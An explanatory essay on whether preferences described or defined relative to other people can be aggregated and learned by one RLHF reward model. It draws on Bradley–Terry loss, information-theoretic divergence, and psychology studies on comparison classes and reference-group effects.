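# Preferences defined relative to other people's: whether they can be communicated, aggregated and learned by one reward model

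## Preferences, reward models and two ways of depending on other people

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee or a short answer above a long one. Economists and decision theorists usually treat such a ranking as something one could describe in full without mentioning anybody else. But many ordinary statements of preference do mention other people. "I like shorter answers than most people" compares the speaker's preference with other people's, while "I want what my friends want" makes the speaker's preference depend on theirs. This difference matters in practice because developers of AI systems collect choices from large numbers of people and commonly fit one numerical model of "human preferences" to all of them.

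### Utility functions, and what choices leave open

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a higher number means more preferred. If a person only ever chooses between sure things, the numbers carry an order and nothing more, so 1, 2, 3 does as well as 1, 2, 300. Choices between gambles carry more information. The classic result here is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1947, which the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on training language models, describes as the result people lean on to justify fitting a single score to human preferences. It starts from four conditions:

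- completeness: the person can rank any two options;
- transitivity: whoever ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C;
- continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: mixing the same third prospect into two options, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone.

If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function for which the person always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

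Even then the numbers are partly arbitrary. Suppose Ana likes coffee best, juice second and tea least, and finds a sure glass of juice exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of coffee and a 60% chance of tea. If tea is 0 and coffee is 1, juice must be 0.4. If tea is 20 and coffee is 70, juice must be 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 40. Both sets of numbers predict the same choices among these drinks and all gambles over them. In general, replacing a utility function $u$ with $a u + b$, where $a$ is any positive number, changes no predictions. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Ana's choices determine that juice is 40% of the way from tea to coffee, but not where zero is or how large one unit is.

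This is harmless for Ana alone, but it causes problems for aggregation, the combining of many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. If Ben prefers tea to coffee, one could add his numbers to Ana's and serve the drink with the higher total. But multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten may reverse the result, and the new numbers fit his choices just as well. Whether anything besides choices could settle the units is the problem of comparing how strongly different people prefer things. Voting avoids units by using only rankings, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness criteria.

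### How a reward model learns from pairwise choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. A developer shows an annotator, often a paid worker, one prompt and two candidate answers, and the annotator picks the better one. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering, and the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". The developer uses many such picks to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs and stands in for human preferences from then on. The developer then trains the language model further to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

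The step from picks to scores rests on a statistical rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives scores $r_i$ that can take any value, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then leaves

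$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The judge's chance of picking one item over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the gap is 0, the chance is even. If it is 1, the judge picks the higher-scoring item about 73% of the time, and if it is 2, about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it was for Ana's drinks.

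The formula does fix the unit of the scores, because doubling every score would change the predicted percentages. But the unit reflects how reliably people pick one option over the other, which need not match how much they care. An annotator who finds one answer very slightly better and picks it every time produces a wider gap in scores than one who cares a great deal about the subject but wavers between the answers.

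For a reward model the items are answers to a prompt. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is for each comparison

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are equal, it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower, it is 2.13. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, which amounts to finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

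The formula has symbols for a prompt and two answers, but none for the person who chose between them. In Lambert's sample code, too, the reward model receives the text of the prompt and answer, plus a marker that separates real text from padding, and returns one number. Richer feedback does not by itself change this. For Llama 2, Meta's developers used graded judgements to subtract a margin inside the loss, so that a strong preference required a wider gap between the two scores than a weak one (they dropped the margin for Llama 3). But the margin describes the pair of answers and still leaves out who judged them. In the standard set-up, then, information about the person can affect the score only through the text, for instance if the user has written in the prompt that they want a short answer.

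The Bradley–Terry model treats every recorded choice as a noisy reading of one underlying strength, so it treats settled disagreement between people as noise. Suppose ten annotators compare the same two answers, and seven pick the short one and three the long one. If the model is free to set the scores for this pair, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma$ of the gap between the scores equals 0.7, which puts the short answer about 0.85 ahead. The best-fitting gap is the same for ten people with identical preferences who would each pick the short answer 70% of the time. Likewise, a population split evenly into two firm camps gets a gap of zero, as it would if everyone were indifferent. With many options, pooling choices in this way acts much like a voting rule called the Borda count.

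### Relative in description, relative in content

The two opening sentences put different demands on such a model. Suppose Maria says "I like shorter answers than most people" and would always pick a 100-word answer over a 300-word one. If everyone else's taste changed overnight, so that most people wanted 50 words, her sentence would become false, because she would now like longer answers than most. She would still pick the 100-word answer over the 300-word one. A change in the people she is compared with, the reference population, can therefore change which descriptions of her preference are true without changing the preference itself. This can be called "descriptive relativity", though the term is not established.

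The same test gives a different result for "I want what my friends want". Tom wants to go to the Thai restaurant because his friends do. If they switch to pizza, his own ranking changes, and so does what he would choose if the decision were his. Preferences like Tom's are interdependent, meaning that their content depends on what other people want or on how well those people fare. They can be friendly, like those of a parent who is content only if the children are, or unfriendly, like those of a neighbour who wants the bigger car. The wording of a preference doesn't reliably show which kind it is. "I want a larger flat than most people have" is worded much like Maria's sentence, but the preference is interdependent if the speaker would lose interest in the flat once everyone had one that size.

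An ordinary utility function over answers is enough to represent Maria's preferences. Other people matter only when she, or somebody modelling her, wants to describe what is distinctive about that function. Tom's utility function needs more detailed options. "Thai food" is at least two options for him, Thai food when his friends want it and Thai food when they don't, so a function that takes only the restaurant as input will sometimes be wrong about him. To represent Maria's preferences, the standard reward model, with the loss above, would need the chooser's identity as an additional input. To represent Tom's, it would also need to include what other people want.

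### Where the question enters the literature on RLHF

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace RLHF back through economics, psychology and control theory, looking for ideas it adopted without much scrutiny. They separate assumptions, which some theoretical literature supports, from presumptions, which only reflect common practice. Their fourth presumption is that training one model successfully represents the preferences of many users "by aggregating and comparing individual utilities". They add in a note that economists disagree about whether preferences can be aggregated at all, and that RLHF practice treats aggregation more loosely than the economists who accept it do.

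If anything, the wording overstates what the method does. The loss never compares one person's utility with another's, since the training data contain only picks, and each pick enters the average in the same way whoever made it. A pick also doesn't always show what the annotator personally likes. Lambert and colleagues point out that annotators generally work from detailed instructions about which styles and values to favour, and they ask whether professional annotators follow those instructions or their own values. They also ask whether developers should treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal. In the studies they cite, from 2020 to 2022, reward models agreed with people roughly 60 to 75% of the time. The disagreement could come from careless picks, pairs that were nearly equal, or people who want different things, and an overall percentage cannot separate these causes.

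In the same paper, Lambert and colleagues report that a minority of economists consider preferences prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences over their own preferences and over each other's. On this view, a person's preferences are always part of wider social relations, which the paper remarks RLHF does not reflect. A preference over somebody else's preferences would be a clear case of interdependence. For example, a father may want his daughter to enjoy mathematics, and not only to do her homework. Lambert and colleagues cite a 1984 essay by the economist Albert Hirschman for the minority view. Lambert keeps the sentence in his textbook with the same citation, but the lecture credits Hirschman only with the point that people have preferences over their own preferences.

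The lecture is closer to what Hirschman wrote. His essay *Against Parsimony* (Hirschman, 1985) came out in several versions. In *Contra a parcimônia*, the Portuguese translation of 1987, Hirschman notes that the two 1984 texts, including the one Lambert and colleagues cite, were shorter versions of the same work. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he argues there that people can step back from their wants and ask whether they really want to have them. The result is a metapreference, a preference about one's own preferences, which may conflict with what the person keeps choosing and so divide the self. Towards the end he compares this self-criticism to a customer's complaints to a supplier, except that the person criticised is oneself. The 1985 version, in the Spanish translation *Contra la simplicidad* (Hirschman, 2013), gives the same account.

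Hirschman does write at length in the essay about benevolence and public spirit, and he argues that laws against pollution work partly by changing what citizens value. A legislator with that aim presumably has a preference about other people's preferences, but Hirschman does not call it a metapreference or draw any conclusion from it about measurement. His claim about measurement is also milder than the one Lambert and colleagues attribute to him. He holds that one can be sure metapreferences exist only when people's actual choices sometimes change to match them. If the two always agreed, the metapreference would be a mere shadow of the preference, and if they never did, one might doubt that it existed. This is a real difficulty for anyone who records a single choice and trains on it, since one click cannot show whether the person would rather have wanted the other answer. But he does not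 call preferences unmeasurable. Unless the shorter 1984 text has a passage that the longer one lacks, Hirschman supports only the half of the sentence about a person's own preferences, and the half about each other's needs support from other authors.

That leaves four questions open. Can anyone state what a person prefers without comparing that person with others? Can people's preferences be combined when their strengths have no common unit and some of the preferences depend on one another? What does a single reward model learn from people who disagree? Could it instead learn how each person differs from the rest?

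## Why describing one person's preferences involves a comparison with others

Anyone can report a single choice without mentioning other people, such as Maria picking a 100-word answer over a 300-word one. Summing up many choices in a few words involves a comparison with others. Suppose a colleague tells Maria's new assistant that she wants answers that are true, address the question and are in a language she can read. This is correct but tells the assistant nothing new, because almost everyone wants these things. "She likes short answers" is more useful because the assistant would not have guessed it.

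### The argument in steps

Social psychologists have defended parts of the general argument behind this example, and so, more recently, have researchers who adapt language models to individual users. None of those discussed here states the whole argument in this form, so this version is a reconstruction.

1. A listener who hears about a person already has expectations about them, which come largely from what the listener knows about most people.
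2. A description is useful to the listener only so far as it improves those expectations.
3. Telling the listener that the person wants what the listener already expected improves nothing. So a description helps only where the person departs from the expectation.
4. A short description has room for only a few of a person's preferences, so the ones worth mentioning are those departures.
5. Where the person departs depends on what most people want, and so on the reference population.
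6. Therefore, which properties belong in a useful short description of a person's preferences depends on the reference population, even if the preferences themselves do not.

Jones and Harris (1967) came close to this point in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, a study of how people infer someone's opinions from what that person says or does. In their example, an observer who knew that everyone favoured prohibition, the ban on alcohol, would learn nothing about a man by watching him vote for it. They also restate a definition that Jones and Davis had proposed two years earlier, on which an inference from an act to a trait is more informative about the person the further the trait departs from the observer's conception of the average person. The comparison therefore depends on the observer's beliefs, which may be wrong.

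Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, apply a similar premise to language models that write reviews in a particular user's manner. They argue that the system has to compare the user with others as well as summarise the user's own history. For each of several past reviews by the user, their method sorts the reviewers of the same film or book into five groups and picks the most central reviewer from each of the four groups that don't include the user. A language model then lists how the user differs from these four in writing style, emotional tone and content. Two follow-ups apply the same premise with different techniques. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) subtracts other users' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their behaviour, from the user's own. *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling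 in LLM Personalization* (2025) has the language model work out which kinds of difference to look for.

### Measuring a departure in bits

Information theory makes steps 2 and 3 exact. If a listener assigns probability $q$ to an event, the surprise when it happens is $-\log_2 q$ bits. An event with probability one half, such as a fair coin landing heads, has a surprise of one bit, and a certain event has none.

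Suppose people on average pick the short answer over the long one 90% of the time, and a listener expects this of everybody. A pick of the short answer then carries 0.15 bits of surprise, and a pick of the long one 3.32. Omar picks the short answer only 10% of the time, so the listener's average surprise at his choices is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 3.32, or about 3.00 bits. Somebody who knew Omar's true rate would be surprised by only 0.47 bits on average. Knowing how Omar chooses therefore reduces the average surprise by about 2.5 bits per choice.

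Mathematicians call this difference the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write $p_i$ for the probability that person $i$ picks the short answer and $\bar p$ for the average of these probabilities in the population. Then

$$D(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) = p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{\bar p} + (1-p_i)\log_2\frac{1-p_i}{1-\bar p}.$$

The divergence is zero if the person chooses exactly as the average predicts and positive otherwise. Averaging it over all $n$ people gives the mutual information between identity and choice, which is how much it helps, on average, to know who is choosing:

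$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i).$$

Here $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the average surprise left over for someone who knows the probability $p$.

If everyone picks the accurate answer over the inaccurate one 95% of the time, every $p_i$ equals the average, so knowing who is choosing adds 0 bits. Now suppose half the people pick the short answer 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. The average is 50%, so a listener who knows only the average has one bit of uncertainty about each choice. Knowing who is choosing reduces this to 0.47 bits, so it adds about 0.53 bits. Everyone in this population differs from the average, but nobody is in a minority, because half the population shares each person's preference.

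If only 1% of people choose as Omar does and the average is still 90%, knowing who is choosing adds less than 0.03 bits per choice on average across the population, but 2.5 bits for Omar. A developer who saw only the population figure might reasonably decide that information about individual users was not worth collecting, and Omar would keep getting short answers.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, estimate a quantity of this kind from real data. They train one language model to predict people's ratings from the question alone, and another to predict them from the question plus information about the rater. They measure how useful that information is by how much lower the second model's prediction error is than the first's. Because the first model learns how raters answer in general, a description of one rater scores well only if it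 improves on the prediction that would be made for any rater.

This holds even for descriptions that mention nobody else. In the same study, a language model writes a short "value profile" of a rater from that rater's past ratings, without seeing anyone else's. For ratings of how toxic a text is, one profile includes the phrase "High tolerance for offensive language". A tolerance can only be high by some standard, and since the model saw no other rater's answers, the standard presumably came from its earlier training on text by many people. (How far people apply such standards when they rate themselves is a matter for survey evidence.)

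The formula simplifies the argument in two ways. First, it assumes that the listener knows the population average. A listener who instead expects a probability $q$ for everyone gains $I + D(\bar p \,\|\, q)$ bits, on average over the people described. Suppose everyone picks the accurate answer 95% of the time, but the listener thinks people choose between accurate and inaccurate answers by tossing a coin. A correct description of any one person would give this listener 0.71 bits, but so would a single sentence about people in general. Second, the formula assumes that the listener's expectation is based on other people, which may not be the case. Someone who has made Ana's coffee for ten years learns a good deal from "she's gone off coffee" by comparing it with Ana's own past. Strictly, then, steps 1 to 4 show that a description's usefulness depends on the listener's expectation. The reference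 population matters because it is usually the best source of that expectation when the listener doesn't know the person, as with a new assistant or a language model in its first exchange with a user.

The formula also measures only one choice at a time. In the evenly split population, Lena wavers and picks the short answer half the time, so her divergence from the average is zero. But a listener who assumes that she belongs to one camp or the other will expect two of her choices in a row to match 82% of the time, when they match only 50% of the time. Over two choices, her divergence is about 0.38 bits, so "she could go either way" is informative.

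### The same preferences in two populations

Nadia leaves a law firm to teach at a primary school. When choosing between an AI system's answers, she picks an accurate one over an inaccurate one 95% of the time, a short one over a long one 90% of the time, and one in plain language over a technical one 90% of the time. These rates stay the same when she changes jobs. The averages below are invented figures for her colleagues in each place, and her divergence from those averages is measured in bits.

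| Choice | Nadia | Law firm average | Bits | School average | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate over inaccurate | 95% | 95% | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Short over long | 90% | 90% | 0 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Plain over technical | 90% | 10% | 2.5 | 90% | 0 |

Nadia's colleagues at the firm would describe her as wanting plain language, while her colleagues at the school, where she works now, would describe her as wanting short answers. If the firm sent its description to the school, it would be true but useless, and it would leave out her preference for short answers, which is the one thing her new colleagues need to know.

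In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky described a similar dependence for the features people use to sort objects, and called it the diagnosticity principle. Evers and Lakens (2014) repeat his example in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*. The feature "real" doesn't help people sort a set of actual animals, because all of them have it, but it does help once the set also includes a centaur, a mermaid or a phoenix. In Nadia's case, people take the place of the animals, and their preferences are the features. "Wants true answers" doesn't distinguish between people who look up drug doses, but it does distinguish them from others once the group also includes comedy writers who want made-up headlines.

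### How closely human listeners follow the argument

Logically, a feature shared by everything in a set cannot divide the set. Tversky also made the psychological claim that changing the set changes how similar people find two of its members. His participants saw drawings of a neutral, a frowning and a smiling face, plus a fourth that was either smiling or frowning. Asked to sort the four into pairs, most people put the two faces with the same expression together, which left the neutral face with the remaining one. Other participants chose the face most like the neutral one. They chose the frowning face more often when the fourth face was smiling, by 32 percentage points, and the smiling face more often when the fourth was frowning, by 38 points.

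Evers and Lakens repeated this experiment, and a similar one about countries, in four preregistered studies with about 850 people making the similarity judgements. They found the effect again, but it was smaller, and earlier researchers had suggested another explanation for it. When two of the options are smiling faces, people who think a smiling face is closest to the neutral one divide their choices between them, much as two similar candidates split a vote. The frowning face then looks more popular even though nobody has changed their mind about it. To rule this out, Evers and Lakens also asked participants to rank all the options. With the rankings, the combined effect fell from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.09, which they could not distinguish from zero. One study, in which American online workers judged faces, still showed a shift of 17.5 points, while the shifts in the other three were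 within 3 points of zero. These results put the psychological claim in some doubt, but the argument about descriptions depends only on the logical claim.

Jones and Harris found that people follow the logic of their prohibition example only loosely. In their first experiment, 51 students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba, and were told either that the writer had chosen the side freely or that a teacher had assigned it. They then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable). Support for Castro was the unexpected view at the time, so Jones and Harris predicted that free choice would affect the estimates more for the favourable essay. The averages leaned that way, at 59.6 with free choice and 44.1 without it for the favourable essay, and 17.4 and 22.9 for the hostile one. But the difference between the two gaps did not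 approach statistical significance. In the abstract, Jones and Harris describe the hypothesis as confirmed "with varying strength" in all three experiments, but in the text they say that this one did not confirm it. They conclude overall that people take prior probabilities into account, though perhaps less than a rational analysis would require.

So steps 2 and 3 are safer as claims about what a listener could learn from a description than as claims about what human listeners do learn. The gap between the two is smaller for a reward model, because its training loss is its surprisal at the recorded choices, in slightly different units.

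### Features that people leave out

A description can also be short because the person cares about only a few features. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which of two options they prefer and which features drive the choice. In their example, a chef picks mushrooms for taste, while a collector wants them to look exotic. The chef would give the same reason if everyone else were a chef too. A feature is relevant in this sense if changing it could change the person's choice, which can be found out without comparing them with anyone else. The argument for descriptive relativity does not cover such descriptions.

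Peng and colleagues also treat any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant. Suppose each mushroom has two numbers, the first for poison and the second for weight. A person prefers the mushroom (0, 1) to the mushroom (10, 2) and says that poison was the reason. The procedure then swaps the two weights and adds a training example in which the person prefers (0, 2) to (10, 1). In simulations with six features per mushroom, reward models that learned from these added examples and from people's preferences about single features became accurate after fewer comparisons than models that learned from choices alone. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 online workers gave similar results, and those who described the important features in their own words did not report significantly more frustration than those who only chose between mushrooms.

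Inferring that a feature doesn't matter because a speaker didn't mention it is riskier if speakers leave out what the listener already expects, as they should according to the argument. A chef choosing between two safe mushrooms may well mention taste but not poison, because he assumes that everybody wants to avoid poison. A system that treated his silence as indifference, and then generated examples with every possible level of poison, would learn that he would serve a deadly mushroom if it tasted good enough. Peng and colleagues consider a version in which unmentioned features can take any value, but they use a more cautious one that only swaps values between the two options, which does no harm if neither mushroom is poisonous.

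Their study with online workers cannot show how often silence about a preference would mislead in practice. The participants learned a scoring rule for calculating how tasty each mushroom was, and answered from that rule rather than from their own tastes. They had no reason to think something could go unsaid because everyone wants it.

### A complete list of choices

A full record of a person's choices would describe their preferences completely without mentioning anyone else, so comparison with others is not logically required. But the record would be very long. A hundred possible answers to one prompt form 4,950 pairs. If the person is perfectly consistent, many choices follow from others, but no method can guarantee finding their full ranking with fewer than 525 questions that each compare two answers. This is because a hundred answers can be ordered in 100! ways, and no question is guaranteed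 to rule out more than half of the orders that remain. The next prompt has a new set of answers, so the questioning would have to start again.

Sorensen and colleagues measured such a trade-off. In their four large datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, a rater's past ratings predicted new ratings better than any summary did, but short value profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the past ratings. When the researchers gave every rater one of only two profiles, these still kept 60% of the information for toxicity and 51% for political opinions, but much less for hate speech and moral judgements.

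No practical list covers everything the listener will need, so the listener has to generalise from what it does cover. If Maria picks a short explanation of why the sky is blue, her list of past choices may not show whether she also wants a short answer about the side effects of a medicine. Other people's choices can help, since they show whether those who like short answers on one subject tend to like them on another. The prediction models of Sorensen and colleagues rely on this. They are trained on half of the raters and then predict the other half's ratings from a few examples of each person's own. The examples make no comparison with anyone, but the predictions drawn from them depend on what the model has learned from other people.

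A listener who knew enough of Maria's own choices could understand her preferences without knowing anyone else's. Comparing her with others reduces how much the listener needs to know about her, but sometimes only slightly. Qiu and colleagues had a language model write film and television reviews as particular users would, and had a second model score how well they matched the users' real reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no information about the user, the average score was 0.537. The best method that used only the user's own history reached 0.610, and adding explicit comparisons with other reviewers raised this to 0.613. The comparisons helped more on a measure of word overlap, but most of the gain there also came from the user's own history. These figures probably understate the importance of other people, because the model that wrote the reviews had already learned how reviews usually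 sound from other people's writing. But they don't support the view that a system must explicitly describe how a user differs from others to do well.

### What matters most may be what everyone wants

A list of differences can also leave out the things a person cares about most. A mother might differ from other parents in that she sails, plays chess and hates coriander, and a list of these differences would omit her children. The bits in the table above measure how unexpected a preference is, not how much it matters to the person.

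Treating such a list as a summary of what someone values can lead to badly wrong predictions. Nadia's choices at the law firm show this if we convert them into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula and assume that the scores for different features add up. She chooses accurate answers 95% of the time, which gives accuracy a score advantage of 2.94, and plain answers 90% of the time, which gives plainness an advantage of 2.20. An accurate technical answer therefore scores about 0.75 higher than an inaccurate plain one, and she would pick it 68% of the time.

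Subtracting the law firm's averages from Nadia's preferences leaves only her differences from the firm. On accuracy the difference is 2.94 − 2.94 = 0, and on plain language it is 2.20 − (−2.20), or about 4.39. Someone who treated these differences as her full preferences would wrongly predict that she picks the inaccurate plain answer about 99% of the time. Adding the averages back restores the right prediction, so the differences help only someone who knows the averages.

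Qiu and colleagues allow for this by giving the language model the user's own key history alongside the differences, to keep preferences that the differences fail to capture. Step 4 of the argument needs a similar qualification, because whether a preference is worth mentioning depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on how surprising the preference is. A guest should tell the host about a nut allergy even if half the guests have one, and perhaps even if the host has probably guessed.

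### From relative descriptions to relative preferences

Qiu and colleagues also make a stronger claim than the argument supports. Citing psychological research, they write that differences between people make them unique and that this uniqueness shapes their preferences. Some people may want things because others don't, and their preferences would then depend on other people's. But this doesn't follow from the fact that differences between people are useful for describing their preferences. Nadia's preferences stayed the same while the useful description of them changed, and the same would happen with Maria's if everyone else's taste changed.

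A large divergence from the average is therefore not evidence that a preference depends on other people. Suppose Nadia had a colleague at the law firm, Piet, who also picked plain language 90% of the time, but only because the rest of the firm preferred technical language. Both would diverge from the firm's average by 2.5 bits, and nobody could tell them apart by comparing choices made at the firm on a single day. But if both moved to the school, where almost everyone prefers plain language, Nadia would keep choosing it and Piet would stop.

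## How people's reports of their preferences depend on those around them

If Nadia tells an AI system that she likes short answers, the system still has to work out how short. A hundred words is short for an answer about tax law and long for an answer about when a train leaves. Words such as "short", "spicy" and "strict" place something high or low on a scale relative to a group of similar things, which linguists call the comparison class. *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019), a study of how computer models handle such words, gives the example of Phobos, which is a big moon of Mars but a small celestial body. "Red" doesn't depend on a comparison class in this way, since Mars is red whatever one compares it with.

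A statement of preference can depend on two comparison classes. People who say "I really like spicy food" seldom specify which food counts as spicy or how much liking counts as a lot.

### How listeners fill in the missing comparison

Tessler and Goodman (2022), in *Warm (for Winter)*, proposed that listeners infer the comparison class by considering what a speaker would bother to mention. Suppose Mary sees a basketball player and says "They're tall". She could mean tall for a person or tall for a basketball player. If she would call 80% of players tall for a person and 25% tall for a player (all figures here are invented), a listener who initially thinks the two meanings equally likely should be 0.80/(0.80 + 0.25), or about 76%, sure that she means tall for a person. Now suppose she says "They're short" instead, and would call 2% of players short for a person and 25% short for a player.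 The listener should then be about 93% sure that she means short for a player. Tessler and Goodman's full model also allows for the speaker saying nothing and for uncertainty about where "tall" begins.

To test the model, they recruited 837 online workers in the United States and kept the 750 who passed their checks. Each participant read 36 short scenes in which somebody used a word like "tall", "cold" or "expensive", and then completed a sentence such as "They're tall relative to other ___". The scenes came from 90 sets of three categories, such as basketball players, golfers and jockeys. They paired each category with two opposite adjectives, which made 540 combinations.

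About 60% of the 26,317 usable answers named the narrow category, such as other basketball players. The rest usually named a wider one, such as people. As the model predicted, participants chose the narrow category more often when the adjective was unexpected, as with a short basketball player or a tall jockey. For categories in the middle of the scale, the adjective made no detectable difference. A rival model, in which the listener takes the word literally without considering what a speaker would say, predicted the opposite.

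But this reasoning explained only part of what participants did. A version of the model that used only knowledge about the categories, such as how tall basketball players usually are, accounted for about 14% of the variation between items. When Tessler and Goodman added a general preference for everyday categories, such as dogs rather than Great Danes or animals, the figure rose to 71%. It rose to 77% when they also included how common each category's name is. Listeners seem to rely heavily on default categories, which would mislead them when a speaker has an unusual one in mind.

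Listeners can also use word order to infer the comparison class. Three preregistered experiments in *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference* support the idea that a noun is less likely to set the comparison class when it serves to pick out the object, as in "That Great Dane is big". If the same holds for feedback, a user who writes "This contract summary is too long" might want shorter answers in general, while one who writes "This is too long for a contract summary" is commenting only on contract summaries.

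### Rating oneself against one's neighbours

People who describe themselves in a questionnaire have the same problem, and nobody is there to ask what they meant. Psychologists often use Likert scales, on which people say how strongly they agree with a statement. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002), argued that people answer partly by comparing themselves with those around them, and called this the reference-group effect. In their example, the average man is 5 ft 8 in one culture and 6 ft in another. A man of 5 ft 9 from the first culture will probably feel slightly tall, and a man of 5 ft 11 from the second slightly short. Ranking the two men by how tall they feel would put them in the wrong order.

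Heine and colleagues looked for the effect in a difference that many psychologists take for granted, that North Americans are more independent than East Asians and less inclined to put the group first. Of 76 published comparisons, 42 pointed in this direction and 34 in the opposite one, about what chance would give. But when Heine and colleagues showed a standard questionnaire to 14 specialists on Japan at North American universities, most expected the usual difference on all 23 statements.

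They then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians of European descent who had taught English in Japan, and to 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone answered it three times: once in its usual form, once with "compared to most Japanese" added to each statement, and once with "compared to most North Americans". The table gives average scores on the 16 statements about which the specialists agreed most. (The second scale measures what psychologists call interdependence. "Group-mindedness" avoids confusion with interdependent preferences.)

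| Comparison in the question | Independence, Canadians | Independence, Japanese | Group-mindedness, Canadians | Group-mindedness, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.79 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 2.98 |
| With the other country | 3.81 | 2.81 | 2.50 | 3.24 |
| With their own country | 3.43 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 2.62 |

On the usual form, the two groups did not differ significantly in group-mindedness. The Japanese scored clearly higher when participants compared themselves with people in the other country, and clearly lower when they compared themselves with people in their own. The last result makes sense, since the exchange students, having lived abroad, may well be less group-minded than most people in Japan. But two of the three forms ask for a comparison, so it is not surprising that participants made one, and they may have been repeating national stereotypes.

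To avoid this problem, Heine and colleagues went back to about 1,700 questionnaires from earlier studies, none of which had mentioned a comparison. They reasoned that people who live in the same country compare themselves with roughly the same others, so real differences should show up more clearly within a country than between countries. One way to check is to subtract each group's group-mindedness score from its independence score, which also cancels out any general habit of agreeing with statements. On this measure, European-Canadians were 0.38 points above Asian-Canadians, and Japanese who had spent time in the West were 0.36 above those who had not. Overall, Canadians were only 0.04 above the Japanese.

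Much of this contrast comes from pooling the groups, though. The Canadian average includes the Asian-Canadians, and the Japanese average includes those who had spent time in the West. In the same figures, European-Canadians score 0.40 above the Japanese who had not been to the West, so the comparison between countries does find a difference. But if the usual view is right, these two groups should be much further apart than either pair within a country, and they are barely further apart. That is some evidence for a reference-group effect, but weaker than it appears from the pooled figures. As Heine and colleagues acknowledge, Takano and Osaka took the missing difference between countries at face value and concluded in 1999 that the common belief about Japan is wrong.

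The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* tests the effect on people's ratings of their own social status, which can be compared with an outside measure, national wealth. If people judged their status only against their compatriots, average ratings should be about the same in rich and poor countries. In two international surveys, people in richer countries placed themselves higher. The preprint concludes that people everywhere understand labels such as "upper class" in the same absolute sense, but a correlation cannot establish this. Heine and colleagues never claimed that comparison with others was the only influence on people's answers, and a partial effect could shrink the differences between countries without removing them.

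### Correcting for different standards with anchoring vignettes

If people use a scale differently, one remedy is to measure how differently they use it. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, do this by having respondents rate a few invented people, described in short texts called anchoring vignettes, as well as themselves. Their main example is a question about how much say someone has in getting the government to address issues that interest them. The method works as follows:

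1. Respondents rate their own say on a five-point scale, from "no say at all" (1) to "unlimited say" (5).
2. They rate five invented people, all of whom lack clean drinking water, on the same scale. Alison, at the top, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to act and looks set to win. Jane, in the middle, thinks it futile to vote for the opposition because the government is certain to win. Moses, at the bottom, cannot vote and suffers in silence.
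3. The researcher notes where each respondent's self-rating falls among that respondent's ratings of the five people, and compares respondents by this position instead of by the original number.

Suppose Li rates her own say at 3 and Moses's at 4, while Carlos rates his own at 2 and Moses's at 1. Li rates herself higher than Carlos rates himself, but the method ranks Carlos above Li because he thinks he has more say than Moses and she thinks she has less.

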